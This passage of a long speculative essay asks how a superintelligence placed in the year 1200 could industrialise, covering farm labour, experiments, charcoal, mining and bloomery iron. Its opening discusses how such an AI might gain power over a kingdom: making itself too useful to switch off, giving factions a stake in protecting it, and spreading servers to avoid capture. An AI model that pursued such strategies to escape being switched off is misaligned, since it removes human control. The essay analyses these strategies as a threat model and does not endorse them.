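One of Grace's readers thought a time traveller would gain more from having two dozen companions instead of none than from having a million instead of two dozen. The reader who had cited the conquistadors agreed that a lone person would have less knowledge, equipment and credibility than a few hundred people, and would be far more vulnerable. A superintelligence has the knowledge and can run several copies of itself, but it is otherwise more exposed than a lone traveller because it can't walk, hide, feed itself or fight.

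Several readers therefore recommended befriending a strong king. The king would supply money and soldiers, and do the political work that a technical adviser may be bad at. Kokotajlo imagines something similar for the present day, with one side in a human conflict taking advice from AIs that have somehow become the real rulers by the end. A medieval king could defend against this simply by covering the machine's solar panels. As long as he is able and willing to do that, the machine has not taken over.

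The superintelligence might get past this stage by making itself too useful for anyone to switch off, or by giving several factions a stake in protecting it. Awe would probably not be enough. As Kokotajlo points out, the story that the Aztecs and Incas took the Spaniards for gods is mostly legend. The Incas decided quite early that the Spaniards were ordinary men. A talking machine would be stranger than a man on a horse, but guards who saw it every day would soon learn that it stops working when the power fails.

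Guards have often turned on the rulers they protected. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperors, killed the emperor Pertinax and auctioned off his throne. A human ruler in danger can run, as Cortés did from Tenochtitlan, but a superintelligence would have to move its hardware. One server with its batteries and 300 solar panels weighs about nine tonnes, nearly 20 ox-cart loads, and the panels are made of glass that could break on the way.

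Interpreters would have power over the superintelligence too. Cortés first spoke to the Aztecs through two people, a Spaniard who translated his words into Maya and a woman named Malintzin who translated the Maya into Nahuatl, the Aztec language. Either could have changed the meaning without his knowing. The superintelligence would soon learn to speak directly to the people around it, but it would communicate with the provinces by letter. Most people in 1200 couldn't read, so it would depend on whoever read its letters aloud and wrote back with the answers.

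Cortés and Pizarro each gained control of an empire by capturing the ruler everybody obeyed. A superintelligence that ruled from a single computer could be captured the same way. Its best protection is probably to spread its servers among several towns, so that it could survive any single fire, mutiny or kidnapping. Each town would then need its own panels, guards and people trained to swap chips, and a rival who captured a server might persuade or force the copy running on it to give him the same advice.

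## What thinking can replace and what must be tried

A superintelligence that has won over a kingdom can give orders, but its workers don't yet know how to carry most of them out. None of them has bored a cylinder accurately enough for a steam engine or built a pump that holds a vacuum. People learned to do these things over centuries, largely through failed attempts. The pace of industrialisation depends on how many of those attempts the superintelligence could skip.

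### The peasant with a superhuman mind

One LessWrong user argued that a superintelligence could skip nearly all experiments, because it could derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics, from a few minutes of almost any video. In the user's view, scientists needed experiments mainly to convince each other. The user also claimed that a Russian peasant in 1900 with such a mind could have made artificial fertiliser from household goods, grown rich, gained influence through a superior ability to model other people, and then developed nuclear weapons or nanotechnology to take over the world.

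The claim about physics depends on its laws being simple. The user estimated that a program simulating general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, would need fewer than 500 lines. The user argued that few programs that short would reproduce a given video, so a mind that could check them all should find the right one. Another user objected that many wrong theories would fit a short, slightly noisy video just as well.

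Yudkowsky had made a similar claim in a 2008 story, in which a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that such a video is more likely to mislead. Two apples that fall side by side speed up equally and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract each other. They do attract, with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, but a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a closed case to keep out draughts.

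Experiments with AI models partly support both sides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when it was then trained to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. A version that took positions as continuous numbers, trained on slightly noisy data and could look back only a few steps arrived at Newtonian forces. Simulated orbits were therefore enough, which favours the peasant. But the researchers already knew Newton's answer when they chose that design, and the peasant would have to find it without help.

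A few programmers have tried to get language models to repeat historical discoveries. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model that Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 answer. It mostly failed. Because the model is small, these results are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

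Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to infer general relativity from it, and that language models cannot make the leap he made instead. If Einstein did make such a leap, the history also supports the LessWrong user's argument, because one person got most of the way by thinking. But he started from centuries of other people's measurements, including an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

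The fertiliser example is harder to defend. A reply on LessWrong pointed out that a peasant with a perfect mind would still know no chemistry, and nobody learns chemistry by watching a field. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from ammonia. The chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909, using the rare metal osmium as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. To find a cheaper catalyst, chemists at the company BASF had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances by 1912. Even a peasant who guessed the one they found, iron with traces of other oxides, would have needed a steel vessel that could hold hydrogen at 200 atmospheres. The peasant could have made a simpler fertiliser, bones treated with sulphuric acid, but companies had been selling it since the 1840s.

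In the base case the superintelligence arrives with all recorded physics and chemistry, so it is much better off than the peasant. Even the AI models of 2026 know textbook physics well. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 AI answers that physics tests had counted as wrong and found that only 12 contained real physics errors.

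### Laws, local facts and skill

General laws hold everywhere, so a superintelligence can learn them from books. Iron melts at 1,538 °C in any century, and a superintelligence that knows chemistry won't spend years trying to turn lead into gold.

Local facts include how much phosphorus an ore contains and how the clay from one riverbank behaves when fired. Modern geological surveys would help a great deal if the world is our own Earth, because the large ore deposits were in the same places in 1200, but no survey describes every cartload of ore or clay.

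In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a way to make steel by blowing air through molten iron, and several ironmasters bought licences. Their steel was brittle because most British ore was high in phosphorus, while Bessemer had happened to use iron that was low in it. Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and his cousin Percy Gilchrist solved the problem in the late 1870s by lining the vessel with bricks made from burnt dolomite, which let them use lime to draw the phosphorus out. A superintelligence would know this remedy from the start and could save most of those two decades. It would still have to find out whether its own ore contained phosphorus, and get somebody to make dolomite bricks that didn't crumble.

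Making good bricks takes tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear example in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he studied succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and learned from them details such as the need to keep a particular wire short. Wang, in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, calls such know-how process knowledge and expects anyone with detailed instructions but no practice to do badly at chipmaking.

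Measurement can make some tacit knowledge explicit. The length of the laser's wire stopped being tacit as soon as somebody measured it. A superintelligence that watched a smith through a camera could measure the colour of the metal, the angle of each blow and the pauses between them, and would probably write the best smithing manual ever written. A person would still need as long as ever to learn the skill by practising. Local potters and smiths already know their clay and ore, so the superintelligence should begin by asking them.

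### Two weeks for a furnace wall

Suppose the superintelligence wants a furnace that runs hotter than the local ones, and needs a clay lining that can withstand it. It knows which minerals resist heat, so it can suggest a sensible mixture of clay, sand and crushed pottery on the first day. Workers dig and mix the clay, build a wall ten centimetres thick, and then have to let it dry. If they light the fire too early, the water inside turns to steam and bursts the wall. Drying time grows roughly with the square of the thickness:

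t_dry ≈ L²/D

Here L is the thickness and D measures how quickly water moves through the clay. If a test piece two centimetres thick dries in half a day, the wall takes about twelve days. The workers then heat it slowly over about a day, partly because quartz grains in the clay expand suddenly at 573 °C. The wall needs another day or two to cool before anyone can inspect it for cracks. One trial therefore takes about fifteen days, however quickly the machine comes up with the idea.

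The time needed to get a lining right is then

T = N × t

where N is the number of trials that have to follow one another, because each depends on the result of the last, and t is the time per trial. Intelligence mainly reduces N. If craftsmen would have needed forty linings, they would have taken 600 days. A superintelligence that gets there in four takes 60. It can't get N below one, because somebody has to find out whether the lining works.

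Testing several samples at once reduces N further. Suppose the clay melts if it contains more than a certain proportion of lime, and the superintelligence wants to find that limit to within a thousandth of the possible range. With one sample per firing, each firing halves the range, so it needs ten firings. With 31 samples per firing, each firing narrows the range 32-fold, so it needs two.

A clever experimenter can also shorten t, up to a point. Small test pieces dry in half a day, so each test firing takes about two days. Two test firings followed by two full-size linings would take 34 days, compared with 150 days for ten full-size linings. But small pieces don't crack the way thick walls do, and the only way to find out whether slag, the molten waste from the ore, will eat through the lining in three months is to run the furnace for three months.

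### How much more intelligence is worth

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much faster a task goes when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. Economists would call this the marginal return to intelligence. He lists five things that limit it. Things in the outside world happen at their own speed, as when clay dries. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets absolute limits.

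Amodei expects AI to eventually get around many of these limits, for example by designing faster experiments, but never all of them. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That is only a tenfold speed-up, even though he assumes modern laboratories and millions of AIs that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in the first measurements grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than this, so the gain is smaller. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and a superintelligence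 in 1200 would have no satellites or weather stations. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

Several readers answered that people can control a system without predicting it. People can't forecast next month's weather, so they build roofs and store grain. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and a smith works the bellows harder when the fire looks dull. I think this answers most of the objection for furnaces. But another reader noted that this kind of control needs constant contact, because a chaotic system soon drifts once the corrections stop. The superintelligence could watch a furnace through a camera and correct it from minute to minute, but it would have to teach smiths to run distant furnaces without its help.

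*Contra EY*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, disputes Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that designs working molecular machines by calculation, without trial and error. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter plane in 143 days, but its engineers had decades of aircraft to learn from. The Wright brothers took four years to build the first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Forty years passed between Einstein's theory of relativity and the atomic bomb. The post predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies, because it would at first depend on human hands.

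One critic replied that these intervals include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem, or when the right materials didn't exist. That is a good reason not to treat 30 years as fixed. The Wrights' work shows how much the time per trial can change. In 1900 and 1901 they tested one full-size glider a year. They then built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and tried some 200 small wing shapes in about two months. This was still trial and error, but most failed trials now took only minutes. They flew under power two years later.

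The same critic could imagine an AI that appeared in 1760 with little knowledge taking 80 years to establish itself, partly because it would have no computers to expand onto. The superintelligence in the base case starts in even poorer surroundings but with far more knowledge.

### Faster ideas, slower tests

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of calculation replacing experiments. Finding one protein's structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), while AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predictions for free. But Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on some 170,000 structures that biologists had already worked out. At $100,000 each, those structures would have cost $17 billion, and nobody has made a comparable set of measurements of medieval furnace clay.

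Simulations could replace some trials, but they use chips, and a superintelligence that runs only eight at a time to save the rest has little computing power to spare for simulating furnaces. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that even AI research, which happens entirely inside computers, may run short of computing power for its experiments.

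In most sciences, AI has so far sped up the thinking more than the testing. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that read the literature and formed hypotheses in hours, which takes a research team weeks or months. If a project alternates four weeks of this work with eight weeks in the laboratory, removing all the thinking time makes it only one and a half times as fast.

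Untested ideas can pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) ranks validating them first among the problems that AI agents raise for science funders.

Automated laboratories can reduce the backlog by running many trials at once. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by about 40%. Running that many trials one after another, at one hour each, would take about four years.

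Hundreds of small clay samples fit in an ordinary kiln, and six rounds of two-day firings take less than two weeks. But the superintelligence has no robots, so people have to weigh, mix and label every sample correctly, and a few careless assistants could ruin a whole round. The number of trials it can run at once therefore depends on how many careful people it can train and how many non-farmers the farms can feed.

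## Workers, food and the pace of industrialisation

Most people in a medieval kingdom are already busy growing food. Allen (2000), in *Economic structure and agricultural productivity in Europe, 1300-1800*, estimates that about three-quarters of people in most of Europe lived by farming in 1500. His figures for England in 1300, the closest he gives to the date of the base case, put the share at 76%. Nobody counted occupations in those centuries, so he assumed that four out of five rural people farmed. The result is typical of poor countries in the early twentieth century, for which better figures exist. At that share, a farming family feeds itself and a third of another family.

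### Idle hands and small fields

Historians usually measure medieval harvests by the number of grains reaped for each grain sown. Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, a series of essays on peasant life, gives a range from 3:1 on poor land in a bad year to 12:1 or more on good land. Farmers must save one grain for each one they sowed to plant the next crop, so a yield of 4:1 leaves three-quarters of the harvest to eat or sell. In 1378, a manor in Sussex harvested 3.75 grains of barley for each one sown, according to accounts analysed by the British Agricultural History Society.

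Some textbooks put grain yields around the year 800 at 2:1 or less, which would mean replanting at least half of every harvest. Jarrett, in *Outgrowing the Dark Ages*, traces these figures to the historian Georges Duby, who misread a few estate surveys. In one case Duby compared the grain just sown with the grain left in the barns in winter, after people had been eating it for months. Jarrett argues that farms in 800 produced about as much as later ones, so Europe would probably not be much hungrier if a superintelligence arrived then instead of four centuries later.

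Devereaux's calculations suggest that peasant farms had little food to spare because they were short of land, not labour. He uses Roman farming manuals to model a family in which a father and a 14-year-old son have 435 working days a year between them. With unlimited land, they could farm about 30 acres and, in an average year, grow nearly four times what the family needs to survive. But most peasants had three to six acres. On 3.8 acres, the father and son need only 52 days to work their own fields, and they grow less than half of what the family needs. They have to rent more land from someone richer, typically for half the crop. Nearly everyone who doesn't farm lives on food collected through rents and taxes, and the superintelligence's workers would have to as well.

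Peasants in this position tend to stop working once they have a little more than they need to live on, because the next field is poorer and the landlord takes half of what it grows. Devereaux thinks many households needed only 60–80% of their available labour. Rulers drew on the rest. Rome's wars between 218 and 168 BC took about 10–15% of the labour in the Italian countryside, and many medieval lords demanded corvée, unpaid forced work for part of the year.

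A superintelligence with a king's support could use corvée labour to dig canals, cut wood and haul ore. It could not get good furnace-keepers that way, because nobody learns to run a furnace by working one month a year. Sowing and harvest also need almost everybody at once, including many of the women. So skilled workers have to leave farming permanently, and farmers have to grow enough to feed them all year.

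### A region of one million people

Suppose a region has a million inhabitants, of whom 750,000 belong to farming families. The other 250,000 include weavers, millers, carters, priests, servants, soldiers and their children. If half of this second group are fit to work, the region has 125,000 workers outside farming, and nearly all of them already do work their neighbours want. A determined king might reassign one in ten, which would give the superintelligence about 12,500 people to divide among its mines, furnaces, workshops and schools at the start.

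To get more, it has to improve the farms. The new farming share is

f′ = f × c/g

where f is the old share, g is the factor by which output per farming person rises, and c is the factor by which each person's food consumption rises. If better crop rotation, seed and tools raise output by half and people eat as much as before, f′ is 75%/1.5, or 50%. A quarter of a million people can leave the land, and about 125,000 of them are fit to work. That is ten times the original workforce.

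Two corrections change this estimate in opposite directions. Raising the yield from 4:1 to 6:1 increases the harvest by half, but it increases the grain left after setting aside seed by two-thirds, from three parts to five. The farming share could then fall to 45%, and 300,000 people could leave farming. But people also eat better as they get richer. Allen assumes that a 10% rise in income raises the demand for food by 5%. If incomes rose by a fifth, c would be about 1.1, and a 50% gain in output would free 200,000 people instead of 250,000.

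England went through much the same change. Allen estimates that output per farm worker rose by about half between 1500 and 1750, and that the farming share fell from 74% to 45%. *Structural Change and Economic Growth in the British Economy* (2018), which uses wills and apprenticeship records, dates the rapid fall in the farming share to the century after about 1600.

A superintelligence already knows what English farmers had to find out, such as the value of growing clover and turnips instead of leaving fields empty. But it still has to wait for the seasons, and a full crop rotation can take four years. A better strain of wheat also has to multiply before a whole region can sow it. Sowing a million acres, about one for each inhabitant, takes some 54,000 tonnes of seed. Growing that much from one kilogram, with every grain replanted, takes 13 harvests at a yield of 4:1 or nine at 8:1. Peasants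 will also be reluctant to experiment. Devereaux stresses that they farm to reduce risk, since a family that loses its crop to a new method may starve. For a change that took England a century or more, 10 to 20 years seems a reasonable guess.

The gain may not last. *Fruit of the Boom* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) explains that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, whereas a mill can keep adding equally productive workers as long as it has a machine for each. Allen finds that output per farm worker in Italy was lower in 1800 than in 1300, because the population had grown and farming methods had not kept up. In the example, farmers with better methods can at first leave a third of the fields for pasture or woodland. If the population grows by 1% a year, it will be 50% larger after 41 years, and farmers will be ploughing all those fields again. Clean water and hand-washing,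 which might win the superintelligence its followers, would bring that date closer by speeding up population growth.

Women's work may be easier to replace than men's. Devereaux writes that women were probably the most fully employed members of a peasant household. They spent much of their time spinning thread. The spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s were made largely of wood and could run on water power. A medieval carpenter could build one from good instructions, and using it, unlike improving farming, requires no extra land. If I had to choose the superintelligence's first machine, I would choose a spinning machine.

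### How many specialists?

In *Insufficient Data* (2010), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimates that it takes at least 100 million people to maintain modern technology. He reasons that civil aviation alone may need half a million, and that each speciality needs a system to replace those who leave. If 500 people do some obscure but essential job, schools have to train 20 more every year, and somebody has to train the teachers. Unlike the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship, the crew of an airliner cannot keep it in repair with the tools and skills on board.

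His upper bound was about a billion people, roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and industrial China. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) guesses that people in a world of a billion, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* sees no reason to think a billion would be too few. Nobody in this exchange counted jobs, so the figures are informed guesses.

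Hardly anyone farms in the countries Stross had in mind, so his 100 million people would also need far more farmers to feed them in 1200. If the farm surplus can feed only a quarter of the population, 100 million non-farmers require a total population of 400 million, which was the population of the whole world in 1200. With the example's improved farms, they require 200 million, more than three times the population of a typical large premodern empire.

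A superintelligence could manage with fewer people. It doesn't need airliners, and it would replace much of the education and research that Stross includes, because a machine with a complete library doesn't have to train 20 new experts a year to preserve a subject. It also doesn't need everyone at the start, because more complicated products require more specialists, and chips come near the end. England had about six million people in 1750, about 3.3 million of them outside farming, and with the help of foreign trade that was enough to begin an industrial revolution based on coal, iron and steam.

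In the interview with Collier, Ajeya Cotra asked about a society in which AIs make all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do what the AIs tell them. The journalist Timothy Lee thought such a society would need tens of millions of people, though he later said he was unsure whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He argued that machines can do 99% of many jobs, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra thought it plausible that thousands of people working alongside millions of robots would be enough.

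Cotra's and Lee's views are closer than they sound, at least when applied to a pre-industrial start. Cotra agrees that an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies, and expects nearly all of them to be robots. In 1200, all of those bodies would have to be human. Those people would also lack the trucks, cranes and drills that both Cotra and Lee assume, so even Lee's figure of tens of millions may be too low for a society that makes modern chips.

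### Workers who take instructions from a machine

If workers are scarce, the superintelligence might try to get more out of each one. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors:

| Source of the gain | Estimate for a modern economy | In the base case |
|---|---|---|
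| More productive workers | about 2× | partly survives |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | partly survives |
| Office workers moving to manual work | about 2× | almost disappears |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10, in what they call a rough research note.

The last factor depends on AI taking over office work, which frees a large part of the workforce for physical work. A medieval kingdom has few clerks, and most people already do manual work. Moving every scribe and monk in the region to manual work would add a few per cent to the manual workforce.

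The estimate for individual workers comes from studies in which a firm's best employees produce one and a half to two times as much as the average. Davidson and Hadshar imagine bringing everyone up to that level by having workers carry phones or other sensors, through which an AI watches and advises them as they work. At 10,000 times human speed, one copy of a superintelligence could give 10,000 workers its constant attention. But it can't make more cameras and loudspeakers, so it would have to teach foremen and send them out. Thirty foremen who each lead 20 workers can pass on its advice to 600 people, though slowly and with mistakes.

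Muscle power is another limit. A labourer can keep up about 75 watts over a working day, so 10,000 labourers deliver about 750 kilowatts, roughly as much as two large lorry engines. A superintelligence can advise them on how to waste less effort, but its advice won't make them much stronger.

Better organisation has more potential. Davidson and Hadshar note that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Some of that difference probably comes from better equipment, and peasants on separate plots share little work that could be reorganised. In a mine, a shipyard or an ironworks, though, a planner who never loses track of materials could save a lot of time. The boats built for Cortés under Martín López's direction show what skilled management can achieve with hand tools. If advice makes each worker one and a half times as productive and organisation doubles that, output triples.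 This is a guess, and it applies to workshops rather than farms, where land would still limit the harvest.

### Catching up with other people's machines

Several farming countries industrialised after others had already shown how. They are the nearest thing to an experiment on what existing knowledge is worth.

| Country and starting date | Growth of the whole economy | First giant modern steelworks | First chips |
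|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1868 | about 2.4% a year, 1870–1913 | Yawata, 1901 (33 years) | early 1960s (over 90 years) |
| Soviet Union, 1928 | about 5% a year, 1928–1940 | Magnitogorsk, 1932 (4 years) | early 1960s (about 35 years) |
| South Korea, 1953 | 8–9% a year, 1960–1990 | Pohang, 1973 (20 years) | mid-1970s (just over 20 years) |

The ninety years the table gives for Japan don't show how long it takes to develop chips, because nobody made an integrated circuit before 1958. The Soviet Union started with some industry, since the Russian Empire made more than four million tonnes of steel in 1913.

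All three countries sped up their industrialisation by buying equipment and expertise from abroad. The new Japanese government that took power in 1868 hired thousands of foreign experts. It opened a silk mill with French machinery in 1872, and a German company designed and equipped Yawata. Even so, the first furnace at Yawata ran badly. Engineers shut it down in 1902 and did not get it working properly until 1904.

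An American firm from Cleveland drew up the plans for Magnitogorsk, and the Soviet Union was among the biggest foreign customers for German and American machine tools in the early 1930s. It paid for them partly by exporting grain that the state had taken from the peasants. The Soviet case also shows the danger of moving people off the land too quickly. The urban population rose from about 26 million in 1926 to 56 million in 1939. Meanwhile, peasants forced into collective farms slaughtered their animals or could not feed them, the number of horses fell by about half, and at least five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Tractors eventually replaced the horses, but a superintelligence in 1200 would have no tractors to use if it lost half its draught animals.

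South Korea grew fastest and depended most on other countries. The Pohang steelworks used Japanese equipment, engineers and money. When Samsung began making modern memory chips in 1983, it licensed the design from the American company Micron and bought the production machines abroad. American food aid helped feed the country in the 1950s and 1960s, easing the kind of food shortage that would hold back a medieval region.

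An earlier episode in Japan comes much closer to the base case. In 1850 the lord of Saga, in the south-west, wanted iron cannons to defend the coast. Japan still barred nearly all foreigners, so his craftsmen built a furnace by following a Dutch book about a foundry in Liège. Their first castings failed, but by 1852 they were producing usable guns. In 1857 the engineer Ōshima Takatō used the same book to build a Western-style blast furnace near Kamaishi, in the north, which had good iron ore.

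The Japanese craftsmen of 1850 had a book, local materials, hand tools and some water power. They took two years to make a cannon and seven to get a blast furnace working. A superintelligence should do better than a book, because it could look at a cracked casting and suggest what went wrong. The Japanese craftsmen were skilled, but so were many in the China of 1200, where ironmakers had been running blast furnaces for more than a thousand years.

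Kamaishi's later history shows that the right equipment does not guarantee success. In 1880 the government opened a large ironworks there with British furnaces and engineers. The works ran short of charcoal, the local coke clogged the furnace, and the government gave up within about three years. A merchant, Tanaka Chōbei, took over the site and started again with small furnaces. He succeeded in 1886, reportedly on the 49th attempt.

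After the iron stage, Japan could export silk and buy a lathe or a locomotive, but in the base case the superintelligence has nobody to buy from. Its workers have to make each machine with the machines they already have, and skilled workers who build tools aren't free to use them. The growth rates in the table therefore look more like upper limits than forecasts, at least until the region makes good machine tools. One of Grace's readers guessed that even a medieval society with modern schooling, open trade routes and no wars would need three to ten generations to reach modern technology. At 25 years per generation, that is 75 to 250 years, and the upper end of that range is longer than the roughly 210 years that the carefully rationed supply of chips lasts.

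## Fuel, metal and machine tools

A workshop that makes machines needs iron, and making iron takes a lot of fuel. In a pre-industrial society, fuel comes from the land, as food does. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that people in England and Wales each used about 19 gigajoules of energy a year in the 1560s, an average of 600 watts. More than half of this was food for people and fodder for draught animals, and most of the rest was firewood. By the 1850s, energy use per person had risen fivefold, almost entirely because of coal.

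### Wood, water and muscle

Ironmakers mostly got their wood by coppicing, cutting trees down to the stump and letting new shoots grow. *An Estimation of Charcoal and Forest Surface Area Needs* (2012), a two-part study of ironworks in what is now southern Belgium, estimates the harvest at 80 to 100 steres (cubic metres of stacked wood) per hectare every twenty years. It also estimates that 20,000 steres made about 1,600 tonnes of charcoal. At those rates, a hectare yielded about 360 kilograms of charcoal a year.

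The charcoal from one hectare supplies an average of about 320 watts of heat over the year. The 600 square metres of solar panels that power one of the superintelligence's servers supply 24 kilowatts, as much as the charcoal from 75 hectares.

Burning wood directly gives about three times as much heat as burning the charcoal made from it, but the fire isn't hot enough to smelt iron. Devereaux explains that common woods burn at 800–900 °C at most, while a simple iron furnace needs about 1,150 °C. Raw coal usually contains sulphur, which makes iron brittle. To make charcoal, burners stack logs tightly, cover them with clay and let them smoulder for six to eight days with very little air, judging progress by the colour of the smoke. If too much air gets in, the whole stack burns away. If all goes well, the charcoal weighs about a seventh as much as the wood.

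One person working alone needs eight to ten days to turn a cord of wood, about 1.8 tonnes, into 250 kilograms of charcoal. A well-organised team needs three or four worker-days. Charcoal crumbles in transport, and Devereaux cites an estimate that it becomes worthless after five or six kilometres. The Belgian study finds that each furnace needed 4,444 hectares of woodland, which if unbroken would fill a circle 3.8 kilometres in radius. Ironmakers who wanted more iron generally had to build another furnace in another wood.

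Even well-kept woodland limits how much iron a region can make each year, so it hardly matters for a superintelligence whether ironworks destroyed England's forests. Historians used to think they did, and that the shortage pushed the country towards coal. Nef (1977) places the switch to coal between about 1550 and 1700 and stresses the growing need for wood. But the Historical Metallurgy Society's *The supply of fuel for post-medieval metal industries* points out that many estates kept their woods going indefinitely by coppicing. Munro (2012), in *The Revolution in Metallurgy*, describes shortages in some regions and plenty of wood in others.

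Better trees would raise that limit. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization describes a Brazilian steel company that planned to make 500,000 tonnes of iron a year with charcoal from 136,000 hectares, mostly planted with eucalyptus. That is about a thirtieth of the land that the Belgian furnaces needed per tonne, though some of the saving came from better furnaces. In 1200, eucalyptus grew only in Australia and on some islands to its north.

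Mechanical power was scarcer than heat. A horse can sustain about 600 watts, as much as eight labourers, but it eats the produce of a hectare or two. A medieval waterwheel delivered perhaps three kilowatts. The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded about 6,000 mills in England, so their total power was about 18 megawatts, as much as six large wind turbines in a good wind. Waterwheels also stop in droughts and hard frosts.

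### Mines and pumps

Coal would free ironmaking from the woods, but mines fill with water once they go below the water table. On a hillside, miners can dig an adit, a gently sloping tunnel that lets the water run out into the valley. Below the valley floor they have to lift it. The power they need is

P = ρ × g × Q × h

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the volume of water per second and h is the height. Lifting ten litres a second from 100 metres down takes about ten kilowatts, or 20 if the pumps waste half. That is the work of 33 horses at a time, or 100 horses in three shifts.

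Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 did a smaller job of this kind, lifting about nine litres of water a second from a depth of 47 metres. It turned well under 1% of the heat of its fuel into useful work. Assuming an efficiency of 0.5%, it would have needed the firewood from some 800 hectares of coppice, so it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Deep mines needed engines that were themselves built and run with mined metal and coal. Miners got around this by starting with seams near the surface. A superintelligence would have to do the same, so it would need to start somewhere with shallow coal.

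### Iron from a bloomery

Most ironmakers in Europe in 1200 used a bloomery, a clay or stone shaft with holes near the bottom for air. Workers fill it with charcoal and iron ore and pump in air with bellows. The charcoal burns with too little oxygen and gives off carbon monoxide, which takes the oxygen out of the ore:

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The rock in the ore combines with some of the iron oxide to form slag, which melts and runs down. The iron stays solid and collects in a spongy lump called a bloom, which a smith has to heat and hammer many times to squeeze out the remaining slag and make a bar.

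To measure the fuel and labor needed to make iron, the archaeologist Peter Crew smelted bog iron ore in small furnaces like those at Bryn y Castell, an Iron Age hillfort in Wales. He reported in *Historical Metallurgy Vol. 25.1* (1991) that one kilogram of finished bar took about 100 kilograms of charcoal and 25 days of work. In *Bryn y Castell, Ffestiniog, Meirionnydd*, he wrote that each smelt at the fort produced about two kilograms of bloom, which yielded half a kilogram of bar. He concluded from 1,200 kilograms of slag that the fort had made only about 100 kilograms of iron in its whole history.

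Other people have used much less charcoal per kilogram of iron than Crew. At Wareham Forge, a Canadian workshop that reconstructs old methods, 101 experimental smelts used 5.3 tonnes of charcoal to produce 486 kilograms of blooms, or about 11 kilograms of charcoal per kilogram of bloom. By 2009 the workshop's smith expected to need only about four. Both figures leave out the forging, which used much of Crew's charcoal. Wareham Forge (2009) also says that Crew's yield of bar from ore seems low to many smelters. Devereaux uses figures of 14.6 kilograms of charcoal and 12.3 kilograms of ore per kilogram of finished iron.

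Medieval accounts suggest that Crew's labour figure is far too high for a larger works. In 1408–09, the Bishop of Durham's water-powered forge at Byrkeknott made blooms of 15 stone, about 95 kilograms. *Local History Notebook* gives piece rates of sixpence to smelt a bloom, sixpence to work it at the forge and a penny to cut it up, with up to fivepence more when the foreman helped. Charcoal burners in the previous century earned about threepence a day, so smelting and forging 95 kilograms cost four to six days' pay. Crew's small furnaces are good evidence about Iron Age Wales, but a superintelligence would start with a works closer to Byrkeknott.

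### The blast furnace

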